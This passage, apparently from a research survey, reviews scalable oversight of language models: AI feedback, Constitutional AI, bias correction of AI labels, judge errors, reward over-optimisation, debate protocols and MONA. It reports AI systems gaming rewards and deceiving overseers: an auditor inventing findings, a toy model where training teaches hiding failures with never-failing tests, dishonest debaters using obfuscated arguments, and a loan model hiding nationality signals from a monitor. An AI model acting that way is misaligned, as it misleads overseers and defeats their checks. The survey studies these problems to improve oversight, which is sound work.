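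In Shi and colleagues' study, 12.7% of all the questions were ones that people got right without help and Sonnet got wrong. Always picking the right answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The difficulty is knowing when to trust the people. DeepMind's AI rater tended to have low confidence when it was wrong, which made it fairly easy to decide when to use human judgments. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers would most like human corrections on tasks like these.

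Pooling several people's ratings can also improve the signal, without any AI. In DeepMind's study, a majority vote of unaided people was 5.5 points more accurate than a single rater. Carro and colleagues likewise got their best results by adding up separate verdicts. Pooling doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, but it leaves the judgment to people.

### Do developers use these methods?

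*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that there was no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Labs don't publish everything they do, so some could be using these protocols without having reported it.

Whether the statement is true also depends on what counts as such a protocol. Jain and colleagues include Constitutional AI, and developers such as NVIDIA have used AI feedback to train released models, so the statement looks too strong under that broad definition. But in those cases an AI gives the verdict. Among methods that leave the verdict to a person, CriticGPT came closest to production. OpenAI tested it on ChatGPT's training data, with contractors from the pool that helped to train ChatGPT. However, McAleese and colleagues describe this as research and don't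 report that critiques became a routine part of rating.

The time that judging takes may be part of the reason. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim, and McAleese and colleagues' reviewers spent most of an hour on a short piece of code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Critics and debates can improve each human judgement, but a person still has to spend time making it.

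## What changes when an AI does the rating?

A developer can save human time by having a model judge answers instead of people. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used it in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train an Anthropic chatbot to avoid harm without asking people which of its answers were harmful.

### Sixteen principles in place of harm ratings

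Anthropic had already tried to train a harmless assistant with human ratings, but it often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 short principles for each of the method's two stages. One is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

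The first stage starts with a model that human feedback has made helpful but not harmless. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The researchers tell the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it. The new version warns that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After four rounds on each prompt, the researchers train a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

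In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers rescale the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to options A and B so that they sum to one. If these are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, the label is 75% for A, and the reward model learns to score A about 1.1 points above B. Graded labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner.

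Bai and colleagues also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them learned to give more extreme answers. Restricting the labels to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, compared with 0.4 for a 60% label.

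The rest of the training is the same as in RLHF. AI feedback covered only harmlessness, though. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still made more than two fifths of the comparisons.

Crowd workers who tested the finished models found those trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human harm ratings. But Bai and colleagues had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, which gave the models trained with AI feedback an advantage. The human ratings came from an earlier period, when workers had no such instruction, so the models trained on them had probably learned to be evasive. People given the new instructions might have produced labels as good as the AI's.

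### What people still decide

| Decision | Direct human ratings | Constitutional AI, for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an answer better | The developer's instructions and the rater's taste | Written principles and the feedback model's reading of them |
| Which answer wins a comparison | A person | The feedback model |
| What score a new answer gets during training | The reward model | The reward model |
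| Whether the finished model has improved | People | People |

Bai and colleagues point out that even in ordinary RLHF, the policy's reward comes from an AI model and not directly from a person. RLAIF changes who labels the pairs used to train this reward model. It also means developers can no longer check the reward model by seeing whether it predicts human labels held back from training, because the same test with AI labels only measures how well it imitates the AI rater.

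The developer therefore needs people to check the rater too. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons where researchers had already chosen the better answer, many of them about subtle harms. The largest models were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned before choosing.

Human judgement also enters through the rater's training. A list of 16 principles can't define harm, so the feedback model has to rely on what it learned from human writing. The version that reasoned before rating had also learned from human ratings of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues value the list partly because anyone can read it, whereas nobody can summarise tens of thousands of ratings. But the list is only part of the standard, which also depends on what the feedback model learned in training.

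Written principles are easy to revise. When Bai and colleagues trained their policy for too long, it became harsh with users or added stock phrases telling them they were valued and cared for. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and this seemed to help. With human raters, they would have needed to collect new labels.

A single feedback model that misreads a principle will probably misread it the same way thousands of times, whereas if a hundred crowd workers each misread an instruction in their own way, their errors partly cancel out. Bai and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by drawing a different principle for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust.

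### Claude's rankings and Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says Claude uses this constitution to produce several kinds of data that can help train future versions of Claude, including "rankings of possible responses". Crowd workers still choose between answers, according to the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

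Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how much of the signal comes from Claude and how much from people. The constitution also provides little context on how the company builds it into training, as Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, on an Oxford AI ethics website.

The new format probably gives an AI rater more discretion. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. They are discussing how Claude should behave, but the same trade-off arises when Claude ranks answers. A person can easily check whether a rater approved an answer that broke a rule against helping with bioweapons, but will find it harder to check whether the rater gave the right weight to candour and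 kindness in a reply to someone grieving.

A Claude model can also rank answers under a document that other Claude models helped write. The current online version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits several Claude models as contributors, alongside many people, and Askell and colleagues ask current models for feedback on it.

Another Anthropic study suggests that the form of the question matters when an AI judge supplies the reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded each investigation with a single score, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. The reward was harder to exploit when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, but the researchers still had to include some models with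 no hidden behaviours to keep false alarms low. The experiment used one small model, Haiku 4.5, and doesn't describe how Anthropic trains Claude.

### An estimate of a human rating, or a separate source?

Developers can treat an AI rating as a cheap estimate of the rating a person would have given, in which case any consistent difference between the two is an error by the AI. They can also treat the AI as a separate source of feedback and judge its ratings against a written standard rather than against what a crowd worker would probably have chosen.

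These views lead to different responses when a person and an AI rater disagree. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model writes one reply that praises it and one that explains its problems. A crowd worker picks the praise, while an AI rater applying a principle about honesty picks the criticism. On the first view, the developer should correct the AI rater. On the second, the developer should ask which choice fits the principle better, and may decide that the person made the mistake.

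Constitutional AI is closer to the second view. Bai and colleagues used AI labels partly because they disliked how models trained on human labels behaved. But they still had people judge the finished models, following instructions the researchers wrote.

Anthropic now treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. This gives authority to the text and the company that maintains it, rather than to whichever model interprets it. Askell and colleagues warn that training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without Claude knowing. They want people to keep enough oversight to correct such errors. The same reasoning applies to a Claude model that ranks answers, since its reading of the constitution could be flawed in ways it can't report.

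Whether human ratings define the right answer also depends on the question. If a developer wants to know which of two jokes people find funnier, people's reactions are the answer, and an AI rater can only estimate them. But whether a function returns the correct median doesn't depend on what a person or an AI thinks.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, take the first view and work out how to correct the AI's errors. For a prompt and two answers, let

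g = P(a person prefers answer 1)

g̃ = P(the AI rater prefers answer 1)

The AI's bias on that pair is g̃ − g. A developer can't measure this bias on every pair without paying people to label them all. But if people label a small sample that the AI also labels, the developer can estimate the bias from that sample and subtract it from the AI's labels on the other pairs.

Suppose an AI rater compares a new model's answers with an old model's on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new model 72% of the time. On another 500 prompts of the same kind, rated by both the AI and people, the AI prefers the new model 70% of the time and people prefer it 58% of the time, so the AI's estimated bias is 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 60% for the 10,000 prompts.

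The corrected estimate is more precise than the 58% from people alone, which the developer could have used instead. If the AI and the people disagreed on 16% of the shared prompts, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 780 human labels, so the 10,000 AI labels added the equivalent of about 280 human ones. They would add more if the AI and the people disagreed less often.

For training, Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the loss in DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. The corrected loss is

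(1/N) Σ ℓ(ẑ) − (1/n) Σ w · [ℓ(ẑ) − ℓ(z)]

Here ẑ is the AI's label for a pair, z is the human label, and ℓ is the policy's loss when a given label is treated as correct. The first sum runs over N pairs with AI labels, and the second over n pairs with both AI and human labels. If the AI and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero, so that pair adds no correction. If they disagree, the formula shifts some influence from the AI's label to the person's.

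The weight w matters when different models wrote the answers in the two sets, for example when a developer reuses human comparisons of an older model's answers. It is the probability that the newer model would write the two answers in a comparison, divided by the probability that the older model would, so answers more typical of the newer model count for more.

This works only if the two sets overlap. If the newer model writes long programs and the people rated only short functions, no weighting of their ratings can make up for the missing ones. Xia and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the probabilities involved never get too close to zero.

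They also prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. With human labels alone, the sampling error is proportional to 1/√n. With the correction, the part due to the human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is how often the AI and people disagree. That part is a tenth as large as it would be without the correction if they disagree on 1% of pairs, and half as large if they disagree on 25%.

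Xia and colleagues tested the method on a set of labels that they treated as true. They reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI rater, then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. In one task, a small model was trained to complete film reviews positively. A policy trained on the mixed labels without correction beat the starting model on 83.9% of prompts. A policy trained with the correction won on 93.3%, and one trained on all the true labels won on 96.1%.

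The "human" labels in that task came from GPT-4o mini, so the result is weak evidence of how well people can correct an AI. The simulated errors were also unusually easy to deal with, because reversing 40% of labels at random weakens preferences without changing which answer most labels favour. If 90% of people prefer one answer, for example, its share falls to 58%.

Real AI raters can make more systematic errors. Xia and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who reported that AI judges can favour longer answers, answers shown first and models similar to themselves. If a judge's bias toward length is strong enough, it could choose the worse answer almost every time that answer is longer. The correction formula covers such errors, but these experiments didn't simulate them.

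### When the human label is the wrong one

Xia and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, which would do harm in the case of the two median functions. If 60% of hurried raters prefer answer A, the faulty function, and an AI rater prefers it only 10% of the time, then g is 0.6 and g̃ is 0.1. The AI rater's bias is therefore −0.5, and subtracting it brings the estimate back to 0.6, which restores the preference for the faulty function.

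This could happen often on factual questions. In DeepMind's study of whether sentences were accurate, the AI was right more often than individual people. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the AI must have been right in most disagreements. The statistical correction would have counted every disagreement as an AI error.

The formula can still help if the small set contains better labels. A developer could spend the budget for 5,000 quick crowd ratings on 200 verdicts from experts who have time to run tests, and use those verdicts as z. The correction would then move the AI labels towards the experts' considered judgement, though 200 labels give a noisier estimate of the bias than 5,000. The experts would also have to see the same kinds of answers as the AI.

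### Fixes that an AI judge missed

Users often tell a chatbot what is wrong with its answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether AI judges notice when such feedback leads to a better answer. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the feedback, then had an AI judge compare the two revisions.

One part of the study started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote four faulty versions of each answer, each with a single fault of a different kind, for 2,000 faulty answers in total. One kind of fault was leaving out a crucial detail. For example, a command that should delete only inactive user accounts might lose that condition and delete every account. Gemini also wrote feedback, in the voice of a user, explaining how to fix each fault.

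The other part used 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as asking for a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revised the answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and checked whether each revision dealt with it. In a separate test, the same model saw only the user's question and the two revisions, and chose the better one. The last column below covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not.

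| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models, but the judge often failed to recognise the improvement. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a miss, so the 34% doesn't mean it chose the unfixed answer every other time.

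The judge could spot these faults in simpler comparisons, choosing the original answer over the version with a planted fault at least 96.6% of the time. Those two answers were nearly identical except for the fault, whereas two revisions can differ in many ways. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more stylistic changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favoured these over corrections of substance.

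Missing information also seems to have mattered. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could read the feedback, it credited the successful revisions with fixing the fault. Without the feedback, it had to work out which of many differences was important.

### Do models misjudge what they can't fix?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges poorly on questions where it can't fix an answer without feedback. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose between two Qwen revisions of an answer with a planted fault, where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault. Gemini chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed its own version of the answer with or without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback.

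This fits their suspicion, but some faults may be harder for any judge to detect. Testing judges from several unrelated model families would help separate the two explanations. If these faults are harder for every judge, all of them should do worse on the questions that Gemini couldn't fix.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had each model judge its own revisions. Qwen chose the only fixed answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same pairs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.4%, almost the same as the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's 54.6%. Qwen is much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its lower score could reflect general ability as well as any special difficulty with its own work. The two Gemini models may have scored alike because they have trouble detecting the same faults, which is the paper's explanation.

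The results for planted faults are more reliable than those for real conversations. People checked a sample of the AI's decisions about which revisions had fixed the fault. Their agreement with the AI, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real conversations. The figures of 34% and 54% therefore depend on an AI's judgments about which answer was fixed, which people often didn't share. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also couldn't check the judge's choices between revisions against people's, because people found the long, technical answers too hard to compare.

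They suggest that user feedback contains information that models lack, which a developer couldn't get by copying another model or having a model improve itself. Their experiments involved revising answers, not training, so they haven't shown that training on such feedback would improve a model. But if they are right, a developer who uses an AI judge to decide which user corrections to keep could discard some of the most valuable ones.

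These corrections differ from the clicks that may have made GPT-4o flatter its users. A user who points out that a command will delete every account has supplied a fact that the developer can check.

### Why shared errors are worse

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. The preference is a bias only if it goes beyond what their quality justifies, perhaps because the wording or reasoning is familiar. Self-preference can't easily explain the missed fixes in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, because the same model wrote both revisions in each pair.

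*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) looked at similarity more generally, measuring how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. Models' mistakes were also becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

Suppose a policy gets 20% of questions wrong and its judge would also get 20% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of the questions, so the judge can catch four fifths of the policy's mistakes. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, the judge catches none. The judge is 80% accurate either way, so a developer who measures only its accuracy can't tell the two cases apart.

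Training can also reinforce errors that the judge and the policy share. For example, a policy might usually get a question wrong but occasionally get it right. If the judge's mistakes are random and it picks the right answer 80% of the time, the reward model learns to score that answer about 1.4 points higher than the wrong one, and training makes the right answer more common. A judge that consistently makes the same mistake as the policy picks the wrong answer every time, so training makes the right answer even rarer.

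Adding raters helps much less when they make the same errors. If three raters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. The raters will also agree on every question, so a developer who asks people to review only the disagreements will never find these mistakes.

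People share errors too, like the readers who fell for the same arguments. But their mistakes may overlap less with the policy's. The unaided raters in Shi and colleagues' study, for example, were right on some questions that the model Sonnet got wrong, although Sonnet was more accurate overall. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the policy, can still catch 70% of the policy's mistakes. A developer may therefore do better with a less accurate rater whose errors differ from the policy's. A model from another company could be such a rater, but the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests that models with different errors may become harder to find.

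## Does training on a better overseer's judgement produce different behaviour?

A judge that makes different mistakes from the policy will catch more of the policy's mistakes than a judge that makes the same ones. Catching more mistakes affects what the policy learns only if it changes which kinds of output earn the most reward.

### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose a model has failed at a task and can either admit the failure or hide it. Admitting it earns a reward of 0.3. Hiding it earns 1 if the judge doesn't notice and 0 if the judge does. If the judge catches a fraction p of hidden failures, hiding earns 1 − p on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever p is below 0.7.

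When an unaided rater catches 50% of hidden failures, hiding a failure is worth 0.5, so training favours hiding. With an AI assistant, the same rater catches 80%, so hiding is worth only 0.2 and training favours honesty. If the assistant had raised the catch rate only to 65%, training would still have favoured hiding.

But the 80% may be an average. Suppose the assisted rater catches 85% of failures that the model hides in common ways, such as leaving out an error message, and 35% of those it hides in rarer ways, such as writing a test that can never fail. If the model hides 90% of these failures in common ways, the average is still 80%. But the model earns 0.65 when it uses the rarer ways, more than twice the reward for honesty.

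Suppose also that the starting model admits failure half the time, hides it in a common way 45% of the time and hides it in a rare way 5% of the time. With β, the strength of the drift penalty, at 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective gives these results:

| Judge used in training | Admits failure | Hides it in a common way | Hides it in a rare way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 45% | 5% |
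| Unaided rater, catches 50% of both kinds | 12% | 79% | 9% |
| Assisted rater, catches 80% of both kinds | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Assisted rater, catches 85% of common and 35% of rare | 22% | 4% | 73% |

Both assisted raters would catch 80% of the starting model's hidden failures if a developer tested them. But training with the uneven rater produces a model that hides most of its failures, while training with the other produces a mostly honest model. After training, the uneven rater catches only 38% of hidden failures, because the model now mostly uses the hiding methods that this rater misses.

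Training can reinforce ways of hiding that the judge misses, but only if the model sometimes tries them. To know whether a better judge has made honesty more rewarding than hiding, a developer would need to measure detection separately for different ways of hiding, before and after training. Most of the accuracy figures for critics, quotations and debates come from outputs of models that had not been trained against the judge being tested.

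### Over-optimisation without any wrong labels

A policy can exploit the reward model even when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this at OpenAI by using a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of a human judge. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on most of these labels. They then trained a policy on a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

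The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. A simple formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. The constant a reflects how quickly quality improves early on, and b reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero when d is about 2.7 times that value.

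Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they allowed more training before quality fell. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

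Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

In Gao's experiment, the gold judge's labels were correct by definition, so all the damage came from differences between that judge and the proxy trained on its labels. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out a second gap, between people's labels and what those people want, which is close to Dalrymple's concern. A better overseer narrows this second gap, but the policy could still find answers that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately,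 and warned that the formula might fail for models that can.

### Picking good answers or training on the score

A developer can use a score without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, Dalrymple argued that this is safer than reinforcement learning.

He argues that in ordinary writing, answers that look well reasoned are somewhat more likely to be well reasoned, and that a model trained to predict such writing preserves some of that connection. Picking the model's most impressive answers therefore tends to favour good reasoning too. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and can break the connection by making its answers look more impressive without making them more correct.

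Another commenter offered a toy model of this, in which a language model divides a fixed amount of effort among three abilities: giving answers that are both true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. If the last is the most efficient way to persuade, training on persuasiveness moves all the effort there. Picking the most persuasive of many answers doesn't change how the effort is divided, so the chosen answer is still likely to be truer than average.

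Shlegeris doubted that reinforcement learning was worse in general. Under the exact solution of the usual training objective, two answers with the same score keep their relative frequency even if only one is true, much as they would under selection. The commenter with the toy model accepted that the model couldn't represent this solution, and noted that best-of-n sampling over-optimises in practice. Real training may not reach the exact solution. Dalrymple felt only slightly better about RLHF after learning of the result.

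Extreme errors in the score can affect reinforcement learning much more than filtering. One commenter imagined a million normal sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one bad sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If the developer keeps only sentences that score above 99, about 10,000 remain, so the bad one turns up about once in 10,000 draws. With reinforcement learning, no drift penalty works well. Even with the penalty's strength, β, as high as 7,200, the bad sentence would make up about half of all outputs, while a normal sentence with a score of 100 would be only 1.4% more common than one with a score of 0. Capping all scores at 100 would solve this but wouldn't help with errors below the cap.

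Gao's experiments give Dalrymple only limited support. At the same proxy score, gold scores followed a similar pattern under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Best-of-n sampling may still be safer because it has a practical limit. Trained models can produce sentences so unlikely under the starting model that a developer would have to sample about ten trillion answers to find one. Best-of-n sampling would rarely reach such sentences, whether they were exploits or unusually good answers.

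### Stopping to ask the expert again

Developers can reduce over-optimisation by collecting new judgements as the policy changes. If they divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one, Gao's formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by

b · d · ln k

Going from one round to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

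In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested repeated feedback on two kinds of work that automatic checks can't score. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for AI alignment research projects. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. It critiqued outputs in detail and scored them, while a copy of the weaker model was the proxy that supplied rewards during training.

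In one version, the researchers trained the policy on the proxy's scores and regularly had the expert score a small sample of outputs. When the expert's scores began to fall, they paused training, collected critiques of fresh outputs, updated the proxy and resumed. They checked often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In another version, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's critiques at fixed intervals, because proxies updated this way were usually harder to exploit.

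They also trained policies directly on the expert's scores to find out how much improvement was possible. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the expert's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain the methods that used fewer expert grades recovered.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that never learned from the expert | 8% | 39% |
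| Proxy with rubrics based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on the expert's critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning used the expert's time efficiently, but rubrics gave no advantage for research plans. Written critiques improved the proxy more than scores alone. In the story task, a proxy trained only to predict the scores became over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update. A proxy trained on critiques without scores did about as well as one trained on both.

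Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Their "expert" was an AI model, so they don't know how well the savings would carry over to people. They also measured success by the expert's score, so they couldn't detect faults that the expert missed. Even training directly on the expert eventually made the outputs repetitive, and they had to choose when to stop.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

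Fresh feedback from an expert helps only if the expert can judge the new outputs. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Such an argument could mislead the judge even when the honest opponent knew the conclusion was wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

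Suppose a debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some value and no factor above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. If the judge asks about one claim, the dishonest debater can split its range into two smaller ones and make the same claim about each, and the honest debater still can't identify a false claim.

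In this case, the honest debater might persuade the judge that failing to find an error proves little because factoring is unusually hard. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to expose the misleading arguments in their physics debates. A dishonest debater could build a misleading argument from subclaims that would each probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater could then be relying on several plausible falsehoods without knowing which claims were false.

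A long dishonest argument of this kind is hard for a judge to tell from a long honest one. Suppose the dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false and invalidates the whole argument. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding the false one. The other 95% of the time, all 50 steps will be correct, as they would be in an honest argument. A judge who distrusts both arguments will reject the honest one too.

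Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough for such checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They thought many important decisions would need longer and more fragile arguments. In the invented example about hidden failures, a model that defends its work with an obfuscated argument is using one of the methods that the assisted rater usually misses.

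### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. The two AIs divide and debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

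The prover receives a higher reward for identifying larger errors in the estimator's probabilities, but only if it correctly says whether they are too high or too low. Before the final round, the protocol checks for errors by comparing the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims with its earlier estimate. In the final round, it compares the last estimate with the person's judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can rate each subclaim 90% likely to be true and still reject the whole argument, because one of them must be false. If the prover challenges a subclaim at random, it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. Another round of the same strategy leaves an error of about 0.01, so the prover gains very little from hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

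Under certain assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a known positive reward on average, whatever the estimator does, and that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low with only moderately more computation than that prover uses. The second result holds even if the dishonest prover's argument is obfuscated.

The first guarantee requires that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument. It also requires the argument to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable if, for a modest constant ρ,

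P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

For example, suppose a review claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. The protocol rejects arguments that are too fragile, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish those from obfuscated ones, but a prover only needs to find one stable argument for its answer.

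The guarantees may also be hard to use in practice. The honest prover's assured reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d here is the depth of the debate. If ρ is 4 and the depth is 5, the assured reward is 1/4,096, so training would have to be sensitive to very small differences in reward. Under another theorem, the prover answers correctly more than 95% of the time at equilibrium, when neither AI can gain much by changing its strategy. For this theorem to apply with these numbers, provability and stability could each fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

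The proofs assume the person's final judgement is correct, and they don't show that ordinary training will reach the equilibrium. A later version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater could follow the rules and answer honestly while still using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't. A judge who scores only the answer would have no reason to penalise this.

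### Rewarding a step before its results are known

All these methods try to improve the judgement of an output. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) instead changes what the reward covers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to stop a model from learning a harmful multi-step plan, even if the overseer wouldn't recognise the plan as harmful.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises its own reward plus the rewards expected later:

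r(s, a) + E[γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA favours the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without waiting to see what happens. The policy can still learn to work towards distant goals, but training rewards it only for steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

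In one experiment, a Gemini model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided using only the rewrite. An AI monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

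Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to send itself hidden signals about an applicant's nationality. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whose loan it should accept, in neutral terms. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it described the same finances as a cause for concern. The monitor almost never flagged this, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

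With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected its performance. The two methods used the same monitor and the same rewards, so the difference in behaviour didn't come from a better judge. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, a good score for the decision also reinforced the rewrite that made it possible.

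The monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model trained in the ordinary way still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

### What foresight costs

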